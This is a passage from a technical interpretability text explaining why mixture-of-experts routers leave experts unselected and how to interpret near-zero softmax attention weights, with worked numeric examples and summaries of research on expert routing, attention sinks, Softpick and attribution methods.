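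Some systems limit how many tokens an expert may process in each batch and drop the excess, so an expert with a positive margin, even one the router ranked first, can still contribute nothing. *TC-MoE* (Yan, Bin and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes *expert-choice* routing, in which every expert has the same capacity and tokens compete for its places. The relevant rivals are then other tokens, so an expert could be inactive on a word in one batch and active on the same word in another.

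### Tracing the margin back to features

RouterInterp, the method with which Lasy and colleagues trace an expert's margin back to SAE latents, estimates the contribution of latent $f$ to the margin of expert $i$ as

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i,$$

where $z_f$ is the latent's activation, $d_f$ its decoder direction and $\nabla_x m_i$ the gradient of the margin. Deleting the latent should change the margin by about $-c_{if}$.

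If the SAE and the router read the same activations, the gradient is $w_i - w_r$, where $r$ is the expert at the cutoff. Suppose a latent for cooking terms has an activation of 2, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with $w_i$ and 0.8 with $w_r$. The latent then raises the unselected expert's logit by 1 and the rival's by 1.6, so it contributes −0.6 to the margin.

With a softmax router, the weights can show that a feature favours one expert over another, but not whether the unselected expert had evidence of its own. Here, the silent expert appears to have had evidence worth 1 that a rival suppressed. But we could add the same list of numbers to the router's weights for every expert without changing which experts are selected or how their outputs are weighted. If that list overlaps with the latent's direction by −1, the latent now lowers the silent expert's logit by 1 and the rival's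 by 0.4, so it appears to inhibit the silent expert. Only the difference between its effects on the two logits, −0.6, is the same in both versions.

The estimate can also be wrong about the margin. Suppose $k = 1$, the silent expert has a logit of 3, and two rivals have 3.5 and 3.4. A latent adds 1 to the leading rival and nothing to the others. The formula predicts that deleting the latent would raise the margin from −0.5 to 0.5, enough to select the expert. But the leader would drop to 2.5, the other rival would set the cutoff at 3.4, and the margin would be −0.4. Lasy and colleagues note this limitation and add that the formula ignores whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

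To describe an expert over many texts, they keep only the positive contributions, $c_{if}^+$, and compare tokens where the router selected the expert with tokens where it did not:

$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}[c_{if}^+ \mid i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[c_{if}^+ \mid i \notin S].$$

Assigning each latent to at most one expert and keeping the latents with the highest values works well for finding what gets an expert selected. It discards the negative contributions, so the individual $c_{if}$ are better for explaining why an expert wasn't selected for a particular token.

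### How well features predict selection

Lasy and colleagues tested how much routing information the latents carry by training a simple classifier for each expert on about a million tokens. The table gives the average F1 score over experts for one layer of each model. The neuron and principal-component classifiers used as many active inputs per token as the SAE classifier.

| Predictor | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
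|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Strongest neurons | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Strongest principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| SAE latents | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The latents predicted selection best in both models, and at four of the five layers tested in gpt-oss-20b. At layer 16, where the SAE reconstructed the activations worst, the latents scored 0.439 and the neurons 0.559.

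A score of 0.74 leaves a lot unexplained. The router is a linear function of the activations it receives, so a classifier given all of them could in principle predict every selection. Some of the shortfall comes from the SAE's errors, and some from the attention step, which changes the activations after the SAE encodes them.

RouterInterp also uses a language model to write a description of each expert from texts on which the expert's 45 best latents are active. Another language model then uses the description to predict whether the router selected the expert. The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of frequent tokens. Always predicting that the expert was selected would have scored 0.26.

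These descriptions are better than earlier ones but not good enough to explain why the router didn't select an expert for a particular passage. With one of the SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47, so the router never selected the expert in more than half of the passages that matched a description. When a passage fits an expert's description but the router doesn't select that expert, the most likely explanation is often that the description is too broad.

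### One expert, many features

Even with a perfect description of an expert, it would be hard to interpret why the expert was not selected, because its features usually have little in common. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 best latents for each expert, described each one, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 latents should fall into one cluster if it specialised in a single subject, and into about 16.6 if they were spread at random. In the deepest layer tested of each model, they fell into an average of 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. One expert's description combined C and C++ preprocessor directives with spices and herbs.

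The figure of 11 clusters depends on the method. A finer clustering would separate more latents, and two latents for different aspects of cooking could be put in different clusters. Assigning each latent to only one expert may also have split some natural groups. The averages are well below the random figure, so experts have some thematic coherence. But the method would have to be far off for the true number of clusters to be one.

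A comparison with broad subject areas gives a similar result. Across about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and computer code, most experts in gpt-oss-20b received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the total. A few received far more than that share from particular sources.

So when the router doesn't select an expert, we can't conclude that a particular concept is absent, or that every concept on the expert's list is absent. For every latent it assigns to an expert, RouterInterp collects texts where the latent is active but the router did *not* select the expert, and uses them to work out what else selection requires. An active feature is therefore only one influence on the margin, and an expert can go unselected while several of its features are present.

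### Routes that training never compares

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, explain why a trained router may also be a poor guide to which experts would have helped. If $C$ is the model's loss on a token, its gradient with respect to the logit of expert $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_y C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big) & \text{if } j \in S, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

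The router's gradient update compares a selected expert's output with the layer's combined output and raises the expert's logit if a larger share would lower the loss. An unselected expert has no output to compare. Training therefore adjusts the weights among the experts that ran, but does not measure how another set would have done on the same token.

An unselected expert's logit gets zero gradient when the softmax covers only the selected experts. If the softmax covers all experts and the model doesn't rescale the weights, the logit does get a gradient, because raising it shrinks the other experts' weights. But that gradient doesn't depend on what the unselected expert would have output, so the conclusion still holds.

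Balancing losses don't provide the missing information about unselected experts. Yoon and colleagues show that the gradient of the Switch version depends only on the router's probabilities and how many tokens each expert receives. Balancing may cause the model to use an underused expert more often, and a noisy router will sometimes select an expert that would otherwise fall just below the cutoff. In either case, the model still runs only one set of experts per token, so training doesn't measure the loss a different set would have produced.

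The scores are still informative because the router uses the same weights for every token. An expert's logit on a new token therefore reflects how useful the expert was on similar tokens that it processed. A low logit is indirect evidence about the expert, and it is least reliable on tokens unlike the ones the expert has processed.

### Running more experts than usual

The most direct way to test unselected experts is to run them. In *Unchosen Experts Can Contribute Too*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this with Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and normally selects two. Selecting more than two did not reliably improve the model's results on mathematics, general reasoning and programming, and sometimes made them worse.

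Shi and colleagues also ran the model with only one expert per layer, always the one at a chosen rank. With the top-ranked expert, the model's next-token predictions stayed close to normal. They moved further from normal as the rank went from second to eighth, especially at the start of reasoning steps and in arithmetic, and less on punctuation and function words. Shi and colleagues conclude that experts can conflict. Alternatively, experts that work well in their usual combinations might do badly in these new ones because the model never trained with them.

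The method exploits the difference by subtracting part of the weaker run's scores from the normal run's. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 61.8% to 66.9%. This gain is weak evidence about unselected experts, because the weaker run used the second-ranked expert in each layer, which the normal run often selects too.

Brogueira and colleagues took models trained with $k = 2$ and ran them with $k = 8$. The softmax model's loss rose by 0.58 nats per token, while the sparsemax model's rose by only 0.02. The sparsemax model gave most of the extra experts a weight of exactly zero, so much of the harm in the softmax model probably comes from the weight that the extra experts receive.

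### Selected experts with zero weight

The sparsemax model also shows the reverse of an unselected expert with a high score: an expert that gets through the top-k selection and still contributes nothing. Brogueira and colleagues call such an expert a *filler*. With sparsemax and $k = 2$, if only the two leading experts could have positive weights, those weights would be

$$p_1 = \frac{1 + g}{2}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{1 - g}{2},$$

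where $g$ is the gap between their logits. When the gap reaches 1, the runner-up's weight reaches zero, and it stays there for larger gaps. Two similar formulas, normmax and entmax, have thresholds of 1 and 2 in the versions tested. Softmax has none, since its weights are never exactly zero.

| Formula | Threshold for the gap | Tokens left with one contributing expert |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None | 0% |
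| Entmax | 2 | 0.05% |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 6.9% |
| Normmax | 1 | 21.3% |

Sparsemax and normmax would give the runner-up zero weight on the same tokens if they received the same logits. The threefold difference comes from the logits that the routers learned, which had a median gap of 0.40 for sparsemax and 0.61 for normmax. The normmax model also used a single expert on far more tokens in its first mixture-of-experts layer (54%) than in its last (7%).

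A filler has a positive margin but a zero output, so the margin alone would wrongly classify it as active. The zero output is due to a rival, because removing the leading expert would give the runner-up a positive weight, but that weight would show only that the runner-up outranked the remaining experts. Counts of how often an expert is active in such a model should therefore include only positive weights, not all selections.

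### Other routes on difficult tokens

Adding experts changes how much computation the model does, so Yoon and colleagues swapped experts without changing their number. They used the models' own correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At each token they took the 32 experts with the highest logits, added random noise to the logits, and selected the top $k$ again. They repeated this 32 times, recalculated the weights for each set, and recorded the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

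A token is *confident* if its average probability over the 32 alternatives is above 0.9 and *fragile* if it is 0.5 or below. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Usual route was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the usual route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
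| Probability with the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On fragile tokens, the best alternative raised the probability of the next token by 20.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.8 points in gpt-oss-20b, 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 20.8 in OLMoE. In Qwen3, it was smaller in earlier layers, at 11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in the middle.

These figures show that better routes exist, but they exaggerate how badly the router chooses. The best of 33 routes will beat a typical one whenever the routes differ, and the best route is identified here using the actual next token. Yoon and colleagues also report that the usual route's probability closely follows the average of the alternatives, so on fragile tokens the usual route does about as well as a typical alternative.

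The usual route's ranks fit this reading. A randomly ranked route would come first 3.0% of the time and between sixth and tenth 15.2% of the time. On fragile tokens, the usual route came first 0.8% of the time and between sixth and tenth 26.2% of the time. The usual route has no added noise, so it may well lie near the middle of the alternatives, rarely the best or the worst. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge a further bias, that the next token may itself have been a lucky choice, in which case a route that gives it a lower probability isn't necessarily worse.

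A fairer test requires choosing the route without seeing the answer. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, using about 2,000 correct solutions, to prefer the better routes they had found. With the new router, both models they tried, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b, solved slightly more competition problems when given several attempts. But on fragile tokens in the original texts, the average probability of the next token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, even though the router picked the best route more often (1.9% of the time, up from 0.6%). This comparison is rough because the set of fragile tokens changed slightly between the two measurements. Still, this training apparently can't make a router close much of the 20-point gap.

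The experiment is also limited in showing what a silent expert would have done, because an alternative route can replace several experts at once. When it does, a better result can be attributed only to the whole set of replacements.

### "Dormant" experts

Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, make a stronger claim about individual experts. They argue that routers favour common patterns, so experts with knowledge of rare facts get low scores and stay silent when the model needs them. To find these *dormant* experts, they measure each expert's *counterfactual expert impact*:

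$$\text{CEI}_e = \mathbb{E}_{t \in T_e}\big[\ell_{-e}(t) - \ell(t)\big].$$

Here $T_e$ is a set of difficult tokens on which the router selected expert $e$, $\ell(t)$ is the model's usual loss on token $t$, and $\ell_{-e}(t)$ is its loss after removing expert $e$ and sharing its weight among the others. The method rescales the experts' impacts to run from 0 to 1 within each layer. When the model answers questions, the method ranks experts by their router probability plus 0.1 times their rescaled impact. It also selects fewer experts in layers that matter less on difficult tokens and more in layers that matter more, keeping the total about the same.

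| Model | Usual routing | Random experts | Hu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 38.1 | 34.5 | 43.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.6 | 31.0 | 35.5 |

These are averages over six measures of factual accuracy, and the mean gain is 3.1 points. Random experts made the results worse, so not just any change of route produces the gain. But two of the three scores from the TruthfulQA benchmark account for nearly 90% of DeepSeek's improvement, and its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped from 20.0% to 17.5% for DeepSeek and from 36.2% to 34.6% for gpt-oss-20b.

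The impact measure can't show that an expert would have been useful on a token where it didn't run, because $T_e$ contains only tokens where it did. Hu and colleagues support their claim with a plot of experts that have a high impact and a low router probability. But successful specialisation should also produce experts that run rarely and have a large impact when they do.

The bonus is also the same on every token, so it contains no information about the current token. In a layer with 128 experts, the average router probability is below 0.01, and a bonus of up to 0.1 can easily outweigh it. The method may therefore run a few generally useful experts on a large share of tokens. That could well improve factual answers, which would explain the gains even if no expert had detected a rare fact that the router missed.

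### When later layers change their selection

Forcing an expert to run can also change which experts later routers select, because its output changes the activations those routers receive. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects eight of 256 experts per layer, and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which selects eight of 128. On 158 multiple-choice questions, they replaced an active expert with an inactive one at up to three layers, at the last token of the prompt, and measured the change in the gap between the logits of the correct answer and its strongest competitor.

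Gradients predict such changes poorly because switching experts can make the output jump. Suppose $k = 1$, expert A outputs 1 and expert B outputs −1. As B's logit rises past A's, the layer's output jumps from 1 to −1, but the gradient is zero on both sides. Adding up gradients along the way therefore predicts a change of 0 instead of −2, however many points we use.

Xu and colleagues checked whether these switches caused the errors by repeating the replacements on 24 of the questions. They kept the later layers' selections fixed but let the weights of the selected experts change. The predictions came from a method that uses gradients and second derivatives at five points.

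| | Average error, later selections free | Average error, later selections fixed | Average effect that remains when fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.0553 | 0.000249 | 91.2% |
| Gemma4 | 0.1215 | 0.001385 | 92.8% |

Fixing the selections removed almost all of the error but kept most of the average effect. When the selections could change, using 20 points instead of 5 barely helped. This is strong evidence that later switches cause the errors, rather than too few gradient samples. The 91% and 93% compare average sizes, so later switches may matter far more for some individual replacements.

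Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that uses recorded outputs from selected and unselected experts to estimate the effect twice, once with later selections free to change and once with them fixed. It adds the difference to an estimate from derivatives. Its error was 60–63% lower than the five-point method's on Qwen3.6 and 22–47% lower on Gemma4, depending on the set of questions. Among 32 combinations of replacements, it found 79% of the five most influential on Qwen3.6, up from 63%. The improvement on Gemma4, from 78% to 83%, was about as large as its standard error.

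The predictor currently takes more computation than making the replacement and running the model. Running the model is also more accurate, so it is the better choice for studying a few silent experts. Running it twice, once letting later expert selections change and once holding them fixed, would separate the expert's own effect from the effect of the changes it causes in those selections.

### Helping without detecting anything

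A forced expert may improve the prediction without having detected anything. For example, suppose three experts have router logits of 2, 1 and 0.5, with $k = 2$, and each expert outputs a single number that is added to the correct answer's logit.

| Expert | Logit | Output | Usual weight | Weight after replacing B with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| B | 1 | −3 | 0.27 | – |
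| C | 0.5 | 0 | – | 0.18 |

The layer usually outputs 0.73 − 0.81, or about −0.08. After the replacement, it outputs 0.82. Forcing expert C to run improves the answer even though C outputs zero on every token. Most of the improvement comes from removing B, and the rest from A's larger weight. Adding C as a third expert would also change the output, because A's weight would fall to 0.63 and B's to 0.23.

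Harmful selected experts like B do occur. Yan and colleagues removed selected experts one at a time from a model that uses two of its eight experts per token, and found that removing some of them improved the model's predictions. About 40% of selected experts with low weights would have helped with the sign of their output reversed.

They responded by adding experts that always output zero, along with sign-reversed copies of the ordinary ones. In one comparison, the average number of experts doing any computation fell from 2 to 1.82, and average accuracy rose from 48.7% to 49.5%. According to their gradient analysis, a zero-output expert should end up with more weight than active experts that make the prediction worse and less than those that improve it.

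An expert that always outputs zero could give the router's scores something like a natural zero. If an ordinary expert ranks below it, the router has in effect scored that expert as worse than no output. This interpretation is approximate because the gradients compare only experts that ran, and because Yan and colleagues add a loss that favours the zero-output experts to save computation.

The same idea gives a control for forced-routing experiments in any model. After replacing B with C, we can repeat the run with C's output set to zero and every weight unchanged. In the example, the result is 0.82 both times, so C contributed nothing. Setting the output to C's average over many tokens is a stricter control, because it also discounts the part of C's output that doesn't depend on the input.

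If C passes both controls, its output on this token was useful, but possibly for reasons unrelated to the concept. Testing this requires repeating the experiment on inputs without the concept, as with the face and object pathways.

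## Near-zero attention weights under softmax

Attention heads, like routers, compare candidates using scores that have no natural zero. But a head uses a softmax to turn the scores into shares instead of selecting a fixed number of candidates, so every candidate gets some weight and most get very little. A token with a weight of 0.002 may have been irrelevant, or it may have been a good match in a text that contained a better one.

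### How a head assigns weights

A transformer holds a list of activations for every token, and its attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head multiplies the activations by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more of its token's value the head copies:

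$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Here $q$ is the query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position $j$, and $d$ is the length of the query. The score is $s_j$, the weight is $a_j$, and the head's output is $o$. The competing units are the key positions.

Take three keys with scores 6, 3 and 0. As in a winner-take-all block, masking a key means setting its score to minus infinity.

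| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Weight with key 1 masked | – | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Weight with keys 1 and 2 masked | – | – | 1 |

The ratio of two weights depends only on their own scores:

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = e^{s_i - s_j}.$$

Key 2 has about 20 times the weight of key 3 whether or not we mask key 1. Masking a key multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor, so within one head, masking gives us no information that we can't already get from the scores.

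A key can also have a low weight without any strong rival. If one key scores 3 and 1,000 others score 0, the first has the highest score but a weight of only 0.020. The cutoff in a softmax combines all the rivals:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_i}}, \qquad m_i = s_i - \log \sum_{j \ne i} e^{s_j}.$$

The margin $m_i$ is −3.0 for key 2 in the table and −3.9 for the key with 1,000 weak rivals. Interpreting a low weight therefore requires knowing the number of keys.

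An ordinary softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, because $e^s$ is always positive, so exact zeros come only from masking or rounding. Language models mask all later tokens, and the resulting zeros don't show how well the tokens match. In a common 16-bit number format, a weight rounds to zero once its score is about 17 below the highest score. In *Softpick*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) found that just over 4% of the unmasked weights in their two softmax models were exactly zero, all because of rounding.

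### Why no score means "irrelevant"

As with a router's logits, adding the same number $c$ to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because the factor $e^c$ cancels. Scores of 106, 103 and 100 give the same weights as 6, 3 and 0, or 0, −3 and −6. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) concludes that lowering all the scores together can't reduce the total weight, which stays at 1.

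The offset can also differ between queries, because adding the same vector to every key shifts each query's scores by a different amount without changing the head's output. The sign of a score is therefore not evidence of whether a key is relevant.

The simple knock-out is as uninformative for attention keys as it is for experts, because the last remaining key always gets a weight of 1, even if its token is a comma.

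To tell absence from suppression, we need to know how an irrelevant key would have scored for the same query. Suppose we know that key 3 is irrelevant. Key 2 then scores 3 points above an irrelevant key and has a low weight only because of key 1, so it is suppressed. If key 1 is the irrelevant one instead, the scores and weights are the same, but key 2 now scores 3 points below an irrelevant key, which suggests absence.

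### The attention sink as a reference point

Many heads have a position that could serve as this reference. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) explains that softmax has no "null" option, so the weight still has to go somewhere when a query matches no key. Heads often put nearly all of it on one uninformative position, called an *attention sink*, which is usually the first token and has a value vector close to zero. The head's output is then also close to zero, so the head is effectively off.

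*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two examples from earlier research. A head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2-7B is active on computer code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text.

A reference should not depend on the text's content, and some evidence suggests that sinks meet this condition. In GPT-2, tokens in the second half of each text gave the first position an average weight of about 0.56 across layers 4 to 11. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that erasing the identity of the token there preserved 99.7% of this weight, while removing the model's information about position greatly reduced it.

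With a sink, we can measure each key's score from the sink's score for the same query, which cancels the arbitrary offset. If only key $j$ and the sink were available, the key's weight would be

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j - s_{\text{sink}})}}.$$

For key 2, this value is 0.953 if the sink is key 3 and 0.047 if the sink is key 1. Masking every key except the sink and the key under study gives the same value, and this version of the knock-out can distinguish the two cases.

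The comparison is less useful in a long text. A thousand keys that each score 3 points below the sink together get 98% of the weight, even though each would get less than 5% against the sink alone. Their joint effect on the output can be large even if none of them is a good match.

Some models also have hardly any sink to use. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained the same small softmax model in two ways. The first token received an average of 31.6% of attention when the model was trained to predict at every position, and 4.9% when it was trained only on the final answer. Both versions recalled information about equally well. The 31.6% average came from three runs of 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so the same training can produce a strong or weak sink. A researcher has to check that a particular head has a sink before using that sink as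 a reference.

### Tasks that require a sink

Ran-Milo proved that a softmax head can't solve some tasks without an attention sink. In the task used for the proof, each sequence contains a start token, one trigger token and other tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token. Everywhere else, it must output zero.

For a model with one attention layer, the theorem covers every position after the start token except the trigger. As the model's worst error on the task approaches zero, the attention weight that all these positions place on the start token must approach 1, except on a vanishingly small share of sequences.

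The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head put a fixed share of its weight on content tokens at positions where it should output zero. Its value matrix would have to map those tokens to nearly zero vectors. Two sequences that differed only in one such token would then produce nearly the same output at the trigger, even though the correct averages there differ. The head must therefore put its weight on something that carries no content.

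This result supports using the sink as a reference on tasks of this kind. If the sink's weight is at least 0.95, every other key scores at least 2.9 points below it, so no key comes close to matching the query.

ReLU attention replaces the softmax with $\max(s_j, 0)$ divided by the number of positions, so the weights don't have to add up to 1. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU attention model that solves the same task perfectly without a sink, giving the start token no weight at non-trigger positions. In this model, a weight of zero means that the key's own score was zero or negative, regardless of rival keys' scores.

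Experiments on sequences of 16 tokens matched both results. A trained softmax head put nearly all its weight on the start token whenever the trigger was elsewhere, and a ReLU head put almost none there. The two models were otherwise identical, so this is good evidence that requiring the weights to add up to 1 causes the sink in this task.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head put almost no weight on the start token, although other heads had strong sinks. The theorem also concerns a task designed to need an "off" state. It makes sinks in language models less surprising, but it can't show that a given head's sink marks absence.

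### Heads that can output zero

Several alternatives to softmax give the scores a fixed zero. The simplest adds a constant to the denominator:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is equivalent to adding a key with a score of 0 and a value of zero. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces this formula to a 2023 proposal by Miller. It also describes the version in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which replaces the 1 with a learned term $e^b$, so the added key has a score of $b$ instead of 0.

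*Softpick*, which Zuhri and colleagues introduced, can also give exact zeros:

$$a_i = \frac{\max(e^{s_i} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_j |e^{s_j} - 1|}.$$

The table compares the formulas on the running example and on the same scores lowered by 10.

| Formula | Scores 6, 3, 0 | Scores −4, −7, −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 |
| Softmax with an added constant | 0.948, 0.047, 0.002 | 0.018, 0.001, 0.00004 |
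| Softpick | 0.955, 0.045, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| ReLU attention | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Only softmax gives the same weights in both columns. With the added constant, the weights in the second column sum to about 0.02, so the head is almost off.

In Softpick, rival keys can't make a key's weight exactly zero except through rounding, because the numerator depends only on the key's own score. They can still make a positive weight very small, even if their scores are negative. For example, a key with a score of 1 gets a weight of 1 when it is alone and 0.018 alongside 100 keys with scores of −3.

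Zuhri and colleagues compared these formulas in short training runs. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3.

| Formula | Heads with a sink | Weights that are exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 0.16% |
| Softmax with an added constant | 16.4% | 0.12% |
| Softmax with a learned sink term | 8.8% | 0.05% |
| Rectified softmax | 25.6% | 60.7% |
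| Gated attention | 2.0% | 0.73% |
| Softpick | 0% | 92.7% |

*Rectified softmax* has the same numerator as Softpick but leaves negative scores out of the denominator, so the weights on keys with positive scores must sum to 1. It produced many zeros but kept most of the sinks, so exact zeros alone don't remove the need for a sink.

A built-in reference doesn't always replace the first token either. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink term like the one in gpt-oss. The term took most of the spare weight in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. It didn't clearly improve predictions, and MiniMax left it out of the final design. In a model with such a term, both the term and the first token need checking as possible references.

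*Gated attention* keeps the softmax unchanged but multiplies each component of the head's output by its own number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 15-billion-parameter model with gates cut the average attention weight on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gates can turn a head off without changing its attention weights, so a key may have a weight of 0.95 and still contribute almost nothing.

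In longer training runs, Softpick again removed every sink. At 340 million parameters, 63.4% of softmax heads had a sink, while 99.3% of Softpick's weights were exactly zero. At 1.8 billion parameters, 15.0% of softmax heads had a sink, and 95.6% of Softpick's weights were exactly zero.

Softpick makes zeros easier to interpret. The smaller Softpick model performed about as well as softmax, but the larger one was clearly worse, with 43.5% accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 49.4% for softmax. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that negative scores shrink the useful weights in long texts, or that too many heads stay inactive during training. At the end of training, 20.9% of heads in the larger model and 9.1% in the smaller one had almost no output on at least 95% of tokens.

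Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, give a theoretical reason for letting heads turn off. In their model, one token in each sequence carries a signal and the others are pure noise. Several heads specialise in different signals, and the layer averages their outputs. A softmax head whose signal is missing still has to output a mixture of tokens, which adds noise. They prove that softmax is generally not the best choice in this setting.

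Their optimal alternative, *Bayes-softmax*, divides every head's weights by a total computed over all the heads. A key's weight in one head can then be close to zero because a different head has a strong match. We would need the scores from every head in the layer to diagnose such a weight.

### Attributing a small weight

The gradient of a softmax weight with respect to its own score is

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_i} = a_i (1 - a_i).$$

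For the running example, this gives 0.047, 0.045 and 0.002. Unlike the gradient for a candidate excluded by top-k selection, the softmax gradient is never exactly zero, but it approaches zero as the weight does. If key 1's score rose to 12, key 2's gradient would fall to 0.0001 even though its score was still 3.

Taking the logarithm of the weight solves this problem. The gradient of $\log a_i$ with respect to $s_i$ is $1 - a_i$, which is close to 1 when $a_i$ is near zero. Attributing the difference between two scores, $s_i - s_j$, also works because the softmax cancels out.

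Integrated gradients can attribute the weight itself. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use it to find out why a head attends to a particular token. They split the scores into *signals*, each of which comes from one earlier component of the model and lies along one direction that the head reads. If signal $i$ adds $C_{ij}$ to the score of key $j$, its credit for the weight of key $r$ is

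$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_r(t) \Big( C_{ir} - \sum_j C_{ij}\, p_j(t) \Big)\, dt,$$

where $p(t)$ gives the weights after multiplying every score by $t$. The path starts with all the scores at zero and equal weights. Losing keys can therefore get credit here, unlike in a max-pool with a baseline of zero.

Suppose one signal adds 6 to key 1's attention score and another adds 3 to key 2's. We can compare this with a case where the second signal is missing.

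| Scores | Weight of key 2 | Credit to key 1's signal | Credit to key 2's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.047 | −0.71 | +0.43 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.002 | −0.33 | 0 |

The credits add up to the change in key 2's weight from its starting value of 1/3. In the first row, key 2 has support that a stronger rival outweighs, whereas in the second row it has a rival but no support. The small weights alone don't show this difference.

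The support is only relative, though. A signal that adds 3 to key 2 gets the same credit as one that subtracts 3 from keys 1 and 3, because both have the same effect on the weights.

Franco and colleagues study keys that a head attends to. They remove the signals with the most credit, one at a time, until the weight falls below a threshold of $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of available keys and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. Dividing by $n$ accounts for weights shrinking in longer texts. The same procedure could work in reverse for a neglected key, by removing the signals with the most negative credit. In the example, removing key 1's signal raises key 2's weight to 0.91 in the first row but only to 0.33 in the second. With $k = 2.5$ the threshold is 0.83, so key 2 would count as suppressed only in the first row.

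An earlier version of the method used a linear approximation based on the scores before softmax. On a task where GPT-2 has to name the person receiving an object, the new version reduced the average number of components in an explanation from 205 to 85. In Gemma-2-2B, the average fell from 688 to 87. The new version also defines signals more narrowly, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from including the softmax.

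One of Franco and colleagues' GPT-2 examples shows that suppression can happen before the softmax. The text begins "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden" and ends "Jack gave a basketball to". A head in layer 9 attends to "Kelly" and copies the name to the output. According to the trace, an earlier head writes a signal into the word "to" that suppresses "Jack". If this is right, part of the suppression is already in the score, and a small weight on "Jack" doesn't mean that the head detected no name there. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call such interpretations suggestive.

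*AttnLRP*, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, passes credit back through the softmax one score at a time. If $R(a_i)$ is the credit that reaches weight $i$, the rule is

$$R(s_i) = s_i \Big( R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j) \Big).$$

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes how the rule follows from a first-order approximation of the softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the rule by multiplying each score by its gradient.

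The rule's result depends on the arbitrary offset in the scores. Suppose all the credit, 0.047, arrives at key 2's weight. If the scores are 6, 3 and 0, the rule assigns them credits of −0.27, 0.14 and 0. If they are 0, −3 and −6, it assigns 0, −0.14 and 0.001. Key 2's credit changes sign although the head's weights are identical, so we can't tell from the sign whether key 2 had evidence. Franco and colleagues' formula avoids this by keeping each signal's effects on all the keys together.

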